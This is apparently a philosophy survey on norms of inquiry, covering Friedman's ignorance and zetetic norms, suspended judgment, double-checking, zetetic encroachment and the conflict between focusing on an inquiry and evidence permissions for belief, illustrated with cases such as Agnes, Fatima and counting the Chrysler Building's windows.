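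This reply works less well for Agnes, a theoretical physicist in Wagner's paper. Agnes has spent decades studying what, if anything, happened before the Big Bang. In her late seventies she concludes that science will never have enough evidence to settle the question, and she stops inquiring. Wagner compares her with Uriah, an amateur astronomer who has read several theories on the internet, finds none of them convincing and is still looking. Both are undecided, but Agnes has formed a neutral opinion, while Uriah has not yet formed any opinion.

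Wagner concludes that suspending judgment is the act of committing oneself to one's indecision, and that people do this in several ways. In one example, Agnes suspends judgment *agnostically*, by accepting her indecision as the outcome of her inquiry and closing the question. Jane, a juror who is inclined to believe the first of four witnesses, resolves to stay undecided until she has heard the others. Wagner calls this *precautionary* suspension, which is meant to keep the question open. Luke, a lay judge, has heard an illegally obtained recording that the law forbids him to use. He still believes what he heard but works towards a verdict as if he had no view about it, which Wagner calls *hypothetical* suspension.

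On this account, suspending judgment can end an inquiry, as it does for Agnes, or protect one, as it does for Jane. The account also distinguishes two mistakes Agnes could make. If her evidence strongly favoured one theory, her indecision would break a norm of belief. If her evidence were balanced but she gave up after an afternoon, only her decision to stop would be at fault, because it would break a zetetic norm.

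Friedman could reply as she did to a similar case of McGrath's. He imagines someone who has to judge whether an employee should lose their job, expects better evidence next week and is afraid of judging too soon. This person makes themselves incurious until then, and McGrath thinks they are still suspending judgment. Friedman answers that people cannot switch off an interest at will, and that if a genie did it for them, they would be in the null state. Keeping a question in mind takes some effort, and it is hard to see why anyone would bother if they did not care about the question at all. On her account even the mildest interest is enough for suspending judgment, so either Agnes still cares a little about what came before the Big Bang or she has dropped the question.

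Neither description fits Agnes well. She hasn't dropped the question, because she has a position on it that she could defend. And if she heard that a new theory had convinced an old friend who used to share her doubts, she might start looking again. Wagner describes this as a change of mind, from settled to unsettled neutrality, which isn't possible for someone in the null state because they have no view to change.

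Friedman could still say that Agnes gives up an ordinary belief, namely that science cannot answer the question. This belief would explain most of what Wagner explains by an act of commitment. It would also avoid Wagner's claim that Agnes treats her own indecision as the answer, which is strange because indecision could not have happened before the Big Bang. If so, Agnes is undecided and has a belief about the limits of science, and whether to call this combination "suspended judgment" is largely a matter of terminology. Friedman's 2017 paper allows for this retreat by suggesting that suspended judgment may have many forms and that the paper describes one of them, "active suspension".

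The same retreat helps when people lose confidence in their own reasoning. Suppose someone adds up a restaurant bill, then realises they have drunk too much wine to trust the total. They may stop believing it without adding up the bill again. Falbo, in *Inquiry and Higher-Order Evidence*, holds that people can respond rationally to such evidence without inquiring, and that whether they should inquire is mainly a practical matter. Friedman could say that the diner has dropped a belief without suspending judgment in her sense.

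### Checking a locked door

Someone locks the front door, feels the bolt slide and walks to the car, then goes back and tries the handle. They seem to have known that the door was locked and to have inquired into whether it was, and this seems fine unless they do it repeatedly. In an example from Falbo with higher stakes, Fatima, a surgeon, has studied a patient's file and knows that she has to remove the left kidney, but she asks a colleague to confirm it just before the operation.

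These cases count against the ignorance norm and against the stronger norm that Friedman (2017) defends in *Inquiry and Belief*, which forbids inquiring into a question while believing an answer to it. If neither Fatima nor the person at the door is neutral, the cases count equally against the claim that inquirers always suspend judgment.

Friedman replies that some people who double-check have stopped believing by the time they check, so they no longer know the answer and the ignorance norm does not apply to them. Others, she argues, only appear to inquire. A detective who has learned from illegally obtained evidence that Alice rigged an election still has to find evidence that a court will accept. Friedman thinks this detective is no longer inquiring into whether Alice did it, though the detective may be inquiring into where to find a reliable witness. Friedman adds that when someone does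 inquire into a question whose answer they know, the norm implies only that this is inappropriate in one respect, not that it is wrong overall.

The last reply saves the norm but doesn't adequately explain what is inappropriate about Fatima asking her colleague. That she treated a closed question as open is a weak criticism. An alternative norm forbids inquiry only when people are aware that they know the answer. Friedman objects that if inquiring into what one knows were not wrong, becoming aware that one was doing so should not make it wrong. The alternative also handles Fatima's case no better than Friedman's norm does, since she is aware that she knows the answer and her check still seems fine.

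Other philosophers have tried to account for double-checking. *Norms of Inquiry* takes inquiry to be the pursuit of an answer, which may seem pointless for someone who already has it. Haziza (2023), in *Inquiring and Making Sure*, argues that it can be rational to pursue an aim one has already achieved. To double-check is to make sure that one has knowledge, which is still a way of aiming at knowledge. Beddor, in *Inquiry Beyond Knowledge*, instead holds that inquiry aims at credences with the greatest epistemic value. If people can know things without being certain of them, someone who knows that the door is locked may still be able to improve their credence.

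One can also keep the ignorance norm and accept that people sometimes ought to check what they know. *Suboptimal Knowledge; or, Groundwork for a Theory of Epistemic Hygiene* does this by reading the norm as a ban on combining knowledge with inquiry, such as knowing that the door is locked while inquiring into whether it is. If someone who knows the door is locked also ought to inquire, the fault must lie with their knowledge, which is real but defective. This view is consistent, but it oddly implies that Fatima would do better not to know which kidney to remove until her colleague has answered.

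### Confirming that, and asking whether

Flamini doubts that such cases refute Friedman. Falbo and Elise Woodard allow that someone trying to confirm *that* the door is locked need not be asking *whether* it is. If so, someone who double-checks may not be inquiring into a question.

Millson (2020), in *Seeking Confirmation*, finds it plausible that people should not inquire into what they believe, but also that they may seek to confirm it. These claims conflict if seeking confirmation is a way of inquiring. Millson thinks it is, because it sounds odd to say, "I'm not inquiring into whether the door is locked, but it's locked, isn't it?" Flamini responds with a conversation in which a similar denial sounds fine. Fatima's colleague asks whether she is still trying to figure out if the left kidney has to come out, and she says no, she only wanted to be totally sure.

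The distinction is real, but it may not help Friedman much. If the person at the door turns the handle and the door opens, they learn that it was not locked. They chose an act that could have given either answer, and they would have accepted either. Inquiring into whether the door was locked seems to require nothing more.

Flamini defends Friedman's view against two further kinds of case. Michele Palmira describes a middle stage of inquiry in which people favour one answer without yet believing it. They check it harder than its rivals and try to explain away evidence against it. Flamini replies that they still neither believe nor disbelieve any answer they have not ruled out, which may be all the neutrality an inquirer needs. Avery Archer describes Lisa, who knows when Marie Curie was born but panics in an open-book exam, cannot recall the date and searches her textbook for it. Flamini replies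 that Lisa's knowledge is not guiding anything she does then, so a defender of Friedman can say that she has suspended judgment for the time being.

The requirement is now much weaker: an inquirer must only have no currently active belief in any answer not yet ruled out. Flamini thinks even this is false, because of what he calls "explorative disconfirmation inquiries". These are certainly harder for Friedman to explain away, because someone who believes that the door is locked and looks for signs that it isn't is not just confirming that it is. In another paper from the same year, Flamini (2024) argues that one thing people call "suspension of judgment" is a mental act that implies no neutrality and is compatible with belief.

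This is close to hypothetical suspension, which Wagner uses to explain double-checking. Richard believes that a film starts at 8 pm but looks at the online programme to be safe. He sets his belief aside while he checks, without giving it up, and then keeps or revises it.

This proposal also deals with a difficulty that Weatherson (2024) discusses in *Inquiry*. If people may use whatever they know as a starting point for inquiry, as seems natural, then the person in the car could infer that the door is locked from the premise that it is locked, and would never need to go back. Checking makes sense only if they don't use that premise. On this view, an inquirer may have the answer as long as they don't rely on it in the inquiry. This requirement is much weaker than Friedman's, and it fits the locked-door case better.

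### Questions with no true answer

Willard-Kyle, in *The Knowledge Norm for Inquiry*, accepts that inquirers should be ignorant of the answer but adds that they should not inquire into a question unless they know it has a true answer. Ines satisfies both conditions, since she doesn't know whether the book is on the shelf but knows that it either is or isn't. Nobody could satisfy the second condition for the question of why triangles have eight sides, because it has no true answer.

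The knowledge norm is demanding. Nineteenth-century astronomers searched for Vulcan, a planet inside Mercury's orbit that would have explained an irregularity in its motion. Vulcan did not exist, so they could not have known that the question of where it was had a true answer, and by this norm they should not have inquired into it. Willard-Kyle could reply that they should have inquired into whether Vulcan existed, which they knew had an answer. But to find out, they had to work out where the planet would be and point their telescopes there.

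Falbo, in *Inquiry for the Mistaken and Confused*, objects that norms of this kind are too restrictive for people who are not ideal thinkers. Falbo proposes instead that one may inquire into a question only if one cannot rationally be sure that inquiring will bring no epistemic improvement on it. The astronomers meet this condition, because they could not be sure that searching would teach them nothing. So does the person who goes back to the door once, since they may end up more confident that it is locked. Someone who has already tried the handle nine times probably does not meet it, nor does anyone who asks about the colour of Jefferson's Ferrari while knowing that he never had one.

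A belief-only system could satisfy all these norms. It could know that a question has a true answer, not know what it is, and have good grounds for expecting an investigation to help. The norms prohibit inquiry under certain conditions, so a system can also comply with all of them by never inquiring. Whether inquiry also requires a questioning attitude is a separate question.

### Interest as a reason not to believe

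If believing an answer and suspending judgment are rival options, a reason for one is a reason against the other. Friedman suggests that people have reason to suspend judgment when they have reason to inquire, and they may have reason to inquire because a question interests them or matters to them. Together, these ideas imply that interest in a question can be a reason against believing an answer to it. This claim is called *zetetic encroachment*, and its defenders include Errol Lord and Kurt Sylvan.

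Zetetic encroachment could explain a much-discussed pair of cases. Hannah wants to pay a cheque into her bank. The queue is long on Friday, and she remembers that the bank has opened on a Saturday before. If little depends on it, she can reasonably believe that the bank will open tomorrow. If she will be unable to pay her mortgage unless the money arrives by Sunday, the same memory no longer seems enough. Paying her not to believe would not make her belief less reasonable. But the importance of a question makes it fitting to be curious about it, and on Friedman's view being curious involves suspending judgment. The higher stakes would therefore give Hannah a stronger reason to suspend judgment, which could outweigh her evidence.

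One argument against zetetic encroachment assumes that a reason always favours one option over another, never an option on its own. Uriah and Agnes both suspend judgment, but his question is open and hers is closed. If a question is fascinating, that is a reason to suspend judgment in Uriah's way rather than Agnes's. It does not follow that it is a reason to suspend judgment rather than believe, a choice that seems to depend on the evidence. Friedman might deny that Agnes has suspended judgment at all, but this would not save zetetic encroachment. A critic could reply that interest is a reason to keep a question in mind rather than stay in the null state, and that this is not a reason against believing either.

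Another argument uses the fact that curiosity comes in degrees. It is fitting for Hannah to be mildly curious about the bank's opening hours when little is at stake, and intensely curious when a lot is at stake. Any degree of curiosity involves suspending judgment, since it is odd to be even slightly curious about something one already believes. But Hannah's reason for mild curiosity in the first case is as strong as her reason for intense curiosity in the second, because each is the right amount. Her reason to suspend judgment is therefore equally strong in both cases.

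A defender of zetetic encroachment might answer that curiosity rules out belief only above some threshold, so Hannah has a reason to suspend judgment only when the stakes are high. But on this view, once her curiosity passed the threshold, raising the stakes further would make no difference. Yet it seems she would need even better evidence if her family's lives depended on the bank's hours.

A better answer is to deny that Hannah's reasons are equally strong. A reaction can have exactly the right intensity even when there is little reason for it. Mild unease suits a barking dog and terror suits a charging bear, but feeling nothing is a much worse mistake with the bear. If reasons for curiosity vary in strength as reasons for fear do, high stakes do give Hannah more reason to be curious. She could then have more reason to suspend judgment too, so zetetic encroachment survives the argument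 from degrees. This reply does not answer the argument about what reasons favour.

Zetetic encroachment is usually a claim about outright belief. Most philosophers who think the stakes affect what people may believe do not think the stakes affect what credences people should have. If Hannah's evidence supports a credence of 0.9 that the bank will open, she should have that credence however much depends on it. If a system reports only credences, interest in a question would then make no difference to what the system should report.

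## What makes an activity an inquiry

Suppose Ines's train is late. She wonders how late it will be, looks for a departures board, finds it blank and asks a guard, who tells her twenty minutes. A man reading a novel nearby learns the same thing from a loudspeaker announcement. Both now have the same true belief on good authority, so they fare equally well under a norm of belief. But only Ines inquired into how late the train was. Ignorance cannot explain the difference, because neither of them knew the answer beforehand.

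### From a question to an answer

A question arises for Ines when she looks at the clock and realises she doesn't know when the train will come. For the question to arise, she only has to understand it and notice that she has no answer. Most questions go no further than this. For example, she may also notice that she doesn't know who designed the station roof, and think no more about it.

Philosophers disagree most about what happens when Ines takes up a question. Jane Friedman holds that Ines starts to wonder or becomes curious, and in doing so suspends judgment. In *Rules for the Inquiring Mind*, Rosa argues that taking up a question requires both an interrogative attitude, such as doubt or uncertainty, and a desire or need to know the answer. Daniel Friedman, in *Intentions and Inquiry* (2024), treats an intention to answer the question as central.

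Ines then has to choose whether to look for a board, find a guard or search for the train on her phone. To choose sensibly, she needs beliefs about which of these would give her the answer and how long each would take. Some acts of inquiry may be purely mental. Rosa calls it "armchair inquiry" when people work out an answer from information they already have. If Ines knows that the train left the previous station at 8.52 and takes eight minutes from there, she only has to do the sum.

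Otherwise Ines needs new information and has to interpret it. Guilielmo (2024), in *Inquiry, Questions, and Actions*, calls gathering evidence "exploration" and evaluating it "exploitation". One of his examples is the film detective Inspector Clouseau, who manages some exploration but is hopeless at exploitation because he leaps to the wrong conclusions. Ines may also be inclined towards an answer before she believes it, and Palmira (2018) counts this inclination as a distinct attitude.

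An inquiry ends when the inquirer settles the question or drops it. Ines settles hers by coming to know that the train is twenty minutes late. She might have dropped it if a friend had offered her a lift. Guilielmo cites Adolf Reinach, an early twentieth-century philosopher who held that a deliberation ending in "I don't know" has failed. Agnes, the physicist who concluded that science could never settle what came before the Big Bang, spent decades on an inquiry that failed by that standard but was still an inquiry.

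Few long inquiries go through these stages once and in order. A historian who wants to know what part Sylvia Ageloff played in Trotsky's murder may first have to find out who visited his house in Mexico, and that smaller inquiry has stages of its own. Inquiries also have gaps. Rosa compares inquiring to building a house, which the builders are still doing when they have gone home for the night. Inquiry can therefore last for months or years, as beliefs and desires can, and still be an activity rather than a state of mind.

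### A process that a question guides

For Guilielmo, Ines's attitude to the question makes her search for the board and her conversation with the guard parts of a single inquiry. On his account, an inquiry is a structured process that consists essentially of questioning attitudes guiding actions towards an epistemic goal, such as knowing or understanding something. By a process he means, roughly, something that unfolds over time and normally leads to a certain product. It remains the same process as it goes through new stages, and it is incomplete until the product exists. If Ines's phone rings and she forgets about the train, she leaves her inquiry unfinished.

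Questioning attitudes start this process, by leading the person to use capacities such as looking, remembering and reasoning, and then guide it. Guilielmo compares them with intentions. An intention to go to the bakery gets someone out of the house and also makes them turn left at the corner. In his example of an inquiry, a girl playing hide-and-seek asks herself where her little brother is, pictures the likely places and goes from one to the next until she finds him in a closet. Because she is asking where he is, finding the kitchen empty counts as progress. If she stopped asking, she would no longer be inquiring, even if she kept wandering through the same rooms.

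Guilielmo's broad list of questioning attitudes includes wondering, curiosity, deliberating, and considering or examining a question. He leaves out suspended judgment because people can suspend judgment without trying to find out the answer. He does not insist on a particular epistemic goal, and thinks his account is compatible with most of those proposed.

Guilielmo also argues that a questioning attitude without action is not enough for inquiry. Someone may ask themselves how decaf is made and do nothing to find out. He denies that this person is inquiring, and thinks the case counts against the view that inquiring is just being in a certain state of mind. He attributes this view, with qualifications, to Jane Friedman. She can reply that she uses "inquiring" for the state as well as the activity, and that this person is in the state.

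Daniel Friedman gives a reason to reserve the word "inquirer" for people who act, even though this reply makes the disagreement look verbal. Researchers need to know who is seriously pursuing which question, so that they can support a physicist who studies the charges of subatomic particles rather than someone who daydreams about them. He also argues that if daydreamers were inquirers, they would be irrational under ZIP many times a day for not following up their questions. That argument is less convincing, because ZIP applies only to people who want to figure something out, and many daydreamers do not.

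Smith (2020), in *Simply Finding Answers*, defines inquiry as activity aimed at answering a question, and leaves the inquirer's attitudes out of the definition. Guilielmo's counterexample is a quiz contestant who does not know the capital of Honduras and guesses. Smith could reply that the contestant aims to give an answer rather than to find one.

Guilielmo takes a better example from Christoph Kelp. Someone who wants a matter settled might pay a brainwashing service to implant a belief about it. This person has a question, wants it closed and takes an effective means of closing it, but is not inquiring. An inquirer has to gather or weigh evidence. (If the service implanted only truths, and the customer knew this, paying it would look more like asking an expert.)

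### Inquiring without wondering

Falbo and Elise Woodard argue that people can inquire without any questioning attitude. Their main examples are people who double-check, such as Fatima, the surgeon, who can seek to confirm an answer without wondering about the question. In another of Falbo's examples, two operators at a bungee jump each routinely check the equipment, and an operator who already knows that the harness is secure may check it without being curious. Falbo concludes that some inquiring attitudes, such as seeking to verify something, are attitudes to propositions.

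The objection assumes that Fatima and the operators still have something to gain by inquiring. On Falbo's view of the goal of inquiry, they could, because inquirers may aim only to improve their standing on a question, for example by becoming more certain of the answer, understanding it better or correcting a mistake. Falbo describes Gertrude, who wonders why Bertrand Russell gave up smoking. He never did, so she cannot learn the answer, but by inquiring she may lose the false belief that he quit. Archer (2021), in *The Aim of Inquiry*, also argues that improving one's standing on a question is the constitutive aim of inquiry, so an activity without this aim would not be inquiry.

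Guilielmo answers the objection differently for different cases. In one of Woodard's examples, someone knows that they bought some tickets but double-checks to be sure. Guilielmo accepts that this person is inquiring, but says their question is whether they really *know* that they bought the tickets, not whether they bought them. They wonder about that, so they do have a questioning attitude. He denies that the bungee operators are inquiring because, he says, they are only following a code of conduct. He compares them with someone who knows that Jack Ruby shot Lee Harvey Oswald and explains to a doubtful friend how they know.

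His claim about the tickets is hard to sustain. To find out whether they know that they bought the tickets, the person opens their email and looks for them. If they find that the payment failed, they learn that they did not buy the tickets, which answers the original question. Daniel Friedman, following Woodard, also doubts that people really wonder about such elaborate questions.

Guilielmo also suggests that the person mostly wants relief from a nagging feeling, not any epistemic good. But on his account an inquiry needs an epistemic goal, so if relief is the only goal, the person is not inquiring into anything, including what they know. He could say that they want to know whether they know in order to feel better, just as children look for each other in order to have fun. But they might equally be asking about the tickets in order to feel better.

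The comparison with Ruby and Oswald fails because the person who explains how they know gathers no new evidence, whereas the bungee operators tug at the straps and look at the clips, and would presumably stop the jump if they found one open. People often inquire because someone has told them to, so checking only because the rules require it can still be inquiry. Guilielmo is right about an operator who ticks the boxes without looking. This operator differs from a careful one because an open clip would not change what they did, and curiosity has little to do with the difference.

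A better reply would be that a careful operator does have a questioning attitude, because the operator is examining whether the clip is shut, and examining a question is on Guilielmo's list. But the account explains less as the list grows. If anyone who checks something attentively has a questioning attitude, then requiring one for inquiry adds little to requiring a search for an answer.

### An intention to answer

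One of Daniel Friedman's main examples is a disenchanted scientist who runs experiments to answer a question from her employer, though she is not curious about it and does not wonder about it. She is plainly inquiring, and Friedman explains this by her intention to form a *settled attitude* to an answer. A settled attitude is a state such as belief, knowledge or certainty that commits her to the answer's truth and lets her rely on it. On this account, people start inquiring when they act on such an intention, and they continue for as long as they keep it and it guides them. Unlike mere curiosity, an intention puts pressure on people to take further steps and to give up plans that conflict with it.

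The account handles Fatima's case well. She inquires into the same question again. Knowledge was enough to settle it when she read the file, but now that the operation is about to start, she intends to be certain. On this view, when she makes sure that the left kidney has to come out, she is carrying out a plan to answer a question, even if she isn't wondering whether it does.

The account also explains why someone can act like an inquirer without inquiring. Jane Friedman had described a detective, Morse, who investigates a murder he knows he committed. Morse intends only to look as if he is inquiring. He may do everything an honest detective would do up to a point, but if he got close to a decisive piece of evidence, he would cover it up, whereas an honest detective would collect it.

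The requirement of a settled attitude seems too strong, however. A weather forecaster may study the latest pressure readings just to get a better estimate of the chance of rain, without expecting to settle whether it will rain. Daniel Friedman does not count middling credences as settled attitudes, so on his account the forecaster is not inquiring into whether it will rain. Falbo and Archer can say that she is, because she is trying to improve her standing on that question. Friedman could answer that she is inquiring into how likely rain is, and intends to settle that. But this replaces one question with another, and he criticises others for doing the same when they discuss double-checking.

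The disenchanted scientist is also a weaker counterexample than she seems to the view that inquiry requires an interrogative attitude. She isn't curious, but she is uncertain about the answer, and Rosa counts uncertainty about a question as an interrogative attitude. Her job also gives her a need to know, so on Rosa's account she has everything an inquirer requires. Rosa is even willing, "with a bit of strain", to say that a dog searching for a bone it has buried is inquiring into where the bone is. The dog is searching because it is uncertain where the bone is.

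### A question, an attitude and a goal

It is easy to confuse the claims that inquiry needs a question, that the inquirer needs an attitude to that question, and that inquiry needs a goal. The example of the man with the novel seems to support all three, because he had not raised the question of how late the train was, had no attitude to it and was not trying to find anything out. The lack of any one of these could explain why he was not inquiring. A belief-only system that picked up the announcement would have learned of the delay in the same way. Falbo gives the similar example of a sleeper who wakes at a loud bang and immediately believes there was a loud noise.

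In Guilielmo's example, a detective watches soap operas on a sofa all day, and a colleague phones with the latest news of a case he is supposed to be solving. His job gives him a question to answer, but he makes no effort to answer it and may have no interest in it. The example shows that having a question and receiving relevant information are not enough for inquiry. It does not show whether he lacks an attitude that inquiry requires or only a goal.

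Kelp would reject the contrast between the man with the novel and Ines, because he holds that even beliefs people form automatically in perception can result from inquiry. Guilielmo replies that noticing is something that happens to people, whereas inquiring is something they do. Kelp can use "inquiry" more widely, but he would still need a way to mark the difference between the two people on the platform. The announcement ended no inquiry for the man, but if it had come while Ines was looking for a guard, it would have ended hers, even though she did nothing to cause it.

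The claim that inquiry needs a question has the widest support. Rosa points out that people always inquire into whether something is the case, or who did it, or when or why it happened. Smith's definition mentions a question but no attitudes. Falbo and Archer say that inquirers aim to improve their standing *on a question*. Even a routine check of a harness answers the question of whether it is secure. But these points concern how to describe the activity, and they do not show that the inquirer has the question in mind.

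The best support for the claim that inquiry needs a goal comes from cases in which people do the same things for different ends. Morse and an honest detective may examine the same room in the same way, but only the honest detective is trying to find out who committed the murder. Rosa thinks the goal of inquiry is knowledge, Archer thinks it is improvement and Buckareff proposes understanding, but they all assume that inquiry has a goal.

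Guilielmo relies largely on an intuition to support the claim that an inquirer needs an attitude toward the question. He thinks it would be absurd to say that someone was inquiring into Caesar's last words if they had never asked themselves what those words were. That seems right, but the disenchanted scientist has presumably asked herself her question too, without being curious about the answer. The cases therefore support the claim that an inquirer must have some state of mind that involves the question, such as an intention to answer it, but not the stronger claim that this state must be curiosity or wondering.

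The weak version may follow from the requirement that an inquiry have a goal. If an activity can aim at answering a question only because the person doing it has that aim, then every inquirer has an attitude that involves a question, and Smith's definition becomes the kind of account it was meant to replace. Smith considers this objection and rejects it.

One way to resist the objection is to consider people who contribute to an activity without sharing its aim. The aim of a census is to find out how many people live in a country. A clerk who types in the returns may not know this. Her typing helps to answer the question, but it would be odd to say that she is inquiring into the size of the population, since the people who planned the census are the ones who want to know it. Someone with no attitude to a question can do much of the work of answering it, but only if someone else has asked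 it.

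## How norms of inquiry conflict with norms of belief

Anyone who is trying to answer a question has to ignore most of the other things they could be learning. Norms of belief don't seem to require this. Friedman argues that norms of inquiry contradict norms of belief here, and that epistemologists should give up some of the norms of belief they have taken most for granted. Her critics generally agree that an inquirer ought to concentrate, but they dispute whether someone who gets distracted and learns something true on good evidence has made the kind of mistake that epistemologists study.

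### An hour outside Grand Central

Friedman imagines that she is in the window business and wants to know how many windows the Chrysler Building in Manhattan has. She stands outside Grand Central Station and counts them, which takes an hour of concentration. Suppose the person counting is instead Ines, who has a summer job at a window company and whose boss needs the number today.

Ines could learn a great deal in that hour. She could learn that a woman at the taxi rank is wearing a green coat just by attending to her. She could also use a lifetime's evidence to work out what time it is in Shanghai or whether she has jogged ten thousand miles in total. Friedman points out that someone who has just seen a person walking a dog could spend the whole hour learning that the person was not walking a peacock, a polar bear or a glass of orange juice. If Ines does much of this, she will lose count.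 To succeed, she has to leave most of her evidence unused, though she doesn't have to believe anything against her evidence.

Friedman's puzzle is a conflict between ZIP, which requires people to take the necessary means to answering their questions, and two permissions. The *evidence permission* allows people at any time to judge whatever they then have excellent evidence for. The *knowledge permission* allows them at any time to come to know whatever they are then in a position to know.

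ZIP is an instance of the general rule that people should take the means to their ends. Friedman is inclined to think that inquirers should take the best means available, but her argument depends only on the claim that they should take the necessary ones. She also limits the argument to urgent questions that the inquirer has good reason to pursue. If Ines had all summer to count the windows, for example, she could watch the crowd today.

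### How one judgment is both permitted and forbidden

Consider a moment late in the hour when Ines will lose count if she attends to anything else.

1. Ines wants to know how many windows there are, and she will not find out unless she keeps counting now. By ZIP, she ought to keep counting now.
2. If someone ought to do something, they are not permitted not to do it. Ines is therefore not permitted to stop counting now.
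3. She cannot both keep counting and judge that the coat is green, so making that judgment would be a way of not counting. She is therefore not permitted to make it.
4. She has excellent evidence that the coat is green. By the evidence permission, she is permitted to judge now that it is.

Let O mean "ought", P mean "is permitted", C mean counting now, and J mean judging now that the coat is green. ZIP gives O(C), which is equivalent to not-P(not-C). Since J rules out C, P(J) would imply P(not-C), so not-P(J). This contradicts the evidence permission, which gives P(J).

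Ines can comply with all these norms by counting, because she doesn't have to do everything they permit. But the norms still conflict, because some permit a judgment that others forbid. If they all belong to epistemology, then epistemology contradicts itself whenever someone has to concentrate. Friedman's everyday examples are working out one's share of a restaurant bill and writing down what a witness says.

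A contradiction arises only when one more distraction would ruin the count. Early in the hour, Ines could glance at the coat and find her place again, and do the same with the next coat. ZIP would then forbid her to look at all the coats without forbidding her to look at any particular one. This is consistent with a permission to look at each, just as a guest may be free to take any slice of a cake but not all of them.

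One could reply that the evidence permission is easily outweighed, so Ines's evidence permits the judgment but she is not permitted to make it all things considered. Friedman answers that people would then often lack epistemic permission, all things considered, to believe what excellent evidence supports, which she thinks is almost as large a change as giving up the evidence permission altogether. Her answer assumes that whatever outweighs the permission is itself epistemic, which several of her critics deny.

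Another reply rewords ZIP so that it requires Ines either to take the means to an answer or to stop wanting one. She could then look at the coat without breaking the rule if she stopped wanting to know the number of windows. Friedman responds that the reworded rule would still forbid her to make the judgment while wanting the number, though norms of belief allow her to do both. And if Ines has excellent reason to find out the number, ceasing to want it doesn't excuse her from counting.

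### Requirements, ideals and states

Some epistemologists hold that people ought to believe what their evidence supports, not just that they may. On this view, Ines ought to count the windows, judge that the coat is green and work out the time in Shanghai, all at once. She can't do all three, so she must break a norm. This conflict sounds worse than the original puzzle, but its premise is easier to reject. Haziza (2023), in *Reconciling the Epistemic and the Zetetic*, points out that the requirement causes problems even when nobody is inquiring, because someone with excellent evidence for two propositions may be unable to judge both at the same moment. Giving up the requirement would not solve the original puzzle, which is about permissions.

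Friedman also considers the view that ideally one would believe everything one's evidence supports. If Ines watched the crowd all hour, she would come much closer to this ideal than if she counted, but she would fail completely at her inquiry. This version of the argument is weaker, because two ideals can differ without contradicting each other, just as the ideal build for a sprinter differs from that for a marathon runner.

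Norms on states don't directly lead to a contradiction either, since having the belief that the coat is green would not distract Ines. Friedman would need a further principle, such as one that permits people to form any belief they are permitted to have. Even without one, she finds it uncomfortable to say that Ines may have a belief that she may not acquire. But people are often in that position with other things, as when a child may own a present that she may not open until her birthday.

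### Distraction and clutter

The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that people should not clutter their minds with trivialities. Epistemologists now call this rule clutter avoidance, and it forbids beliefs that serve no interest of the person who has them. If Ines believes that the coat is green, she could infer that it is green or the moon is made of cheese, that it is green or Paris is in Peru, and so on without end, but none of these beliefs would be useful to her.

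The window puzzle arises even without this rule. In *Inquiry and the epistemic*, Thorstad describes a detective, Holmes, who is interviewing a witness to a murder when he sees a bird flying strangely outside. Holmes is an amateur ornithologist and would love to know why. A belief about the bird would not be clutter for him, but ZIP forbids him to work out why it is flying that way while the witness is talking. If he were on a long train journey with nothing to find out, ZIP would not stop him from inferring trivialities about cheese and Paris, though clutter avoidance would. Friedman says that even knowledge an inquirer wants and needs may have to wait, because nobody can do everything at once.

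### More processing power

Friedman allows that a creature that could record and process far more information than we can might count the windows, take in everything around it and draw inferences from all its evidence at the same time. Flamini adds in *On instrumental zetetic normativity* that inquirers with unlimited time and capacities would never face the conflict. The conflict therefore depends on the limits of people like Ines as well as on the content of the norms.

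A machine with enough cameras and processors might therefore be able to both count the windows and learn about the coat. But greater speed than a human's is not enough to avoid every such conflict. Any body of evidence has endlessly many consequences, so a finite machine with a deadline may still have to choose between drawing more of them and answering its question. A machine with one camera also cannot point it at the building and the taxi rank at once, however fast it processes images. If being able to turn the camera puts the machine in a position to know the colour of the coat, the knowledge permission allows it to find out, but ZIP forbids it from doing so.

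A belief-only system would avoid the conflict for a different reason. It does not want to figure anything out, so ZIP never applies to it. With limited processing, it could form only some of the beliefs its evidence supports, and something other than a question it wanted to answer would have to determine which ones.

### Making all the norms one

Friedman does not think that epistemic norms could regularly contradict each other and still be genuine norms, and she does not see how anyone pursuing an answer could be exempt from ZIP. She therefore gives up the blanket permissions. People are still often permitted to believe what their evidence supports, and Friedman expects the revised norms to allow it when it serves their inquiries "in the right sorts of ways". She leaves the details for later.

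This solution assumes that ZIP is an epistemic norm. Friedman defends the stronger claim that epistemic norms and norms of inquiry are the same. She asks why anyone should care about norms of belief if not because they want to find things out. Since norms of inquiry guide people towards knowledge and understanding, she thinks it arbitrary to call a norm epistemic only if it applies at the moment someone forms a belief.

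In *Zetetic Epistemology*, Friedman (2020) describes walking along the waterfront and wondering why so many boats have names beginning with "S.S." She drops the question because she is busy walking. A week later she wins a boat, looks up the letters and learns that they stand for "steam screw", a kind of steamship. Her boat is a canoe, so she decides not to use the letters in its name. The evidence norm applies when she reads the answer, but it does not bear on whether she was right to drop the question on her walk or to take it up again later.

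People may well care about norms of belief because they want to find things out, but it doesn't follow that those norms should vary with what a person is trying to find out. Shopkeepers care about accurate scales because they want to sell things, yet the standard of accuracy is the same for apples and nails. A defender of the evidence permission could say that people who follow it will have more information for later inquiries, whatever they are about. The permission would then rest on the value of inquiry, even though it sometimes allows a judgment that interferes with a particular inquiry.

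Friedman admits that her solution has drawbacks. Suppose someone who should be working out a restaurant bill listens to the next table instead, and learns that a diner there had twenty-eight people over for Thanksgiving. The listener now knows this, and knowledge seems to require justified belief. It also seems that people are permitted to make judgments that lead to justified beliefs. But on Friedman's view the listener wasn't permitted to make this judgment, so she has to reject one of these principles.

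### Belief as an attitude of inquiry

In a later paper, Friedman argues that believing something is itself a way of taking a position in inquiry. Someone who suspends judgment on a question treats it as open, and someone who believes an answer treats it as closed. Friedman's example is a dice player who needs a double one. Before the throw, a spectator may be 97 percent confident that the player will fail and still treat the question as open. Believing that the player will fail would close the question, so on this view belief is different from high confidence.

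Friedman does not claim that every belief results from an inquiry. Ines never asked about the coat, but if she comes to believe that it is green, she treats the question of its colour as settled. Friedman rejects the view that epistemic norms apply only to belief and similar attitudes. If turning round at a noise and believing that a cat made it are both moves in one inquiry, as in Kelly's example, Friedman sees no good reason for epistemologists to assess only the belief.

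Friedman says that this argument will not by itself extend epistemic norms to the rest of inquiry. It also doesn't solve the window puzzle. Even if believing the coat is green closes a question, whether Ines's evidence is good enough to close it is a separate matter from whether she should be thinking about coats.

### Which belief, and whether to form one

Haziza accepts that ZIP is epistemic and changes the evidence permission instead. On the revised version, someone with excellent evidence for a proposition may judge that it is true if they take any attitude to it at all. Whether to believe, disbelieve or suspend judgment depends on the evidence, but whether to take any of these attitudes may depend on much else, including what one is trying to find out. If Ines takes a view about the coat, she may judge that it is green. The revised norm does not itself permit her to take a view, and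 ZIP forbids her to.

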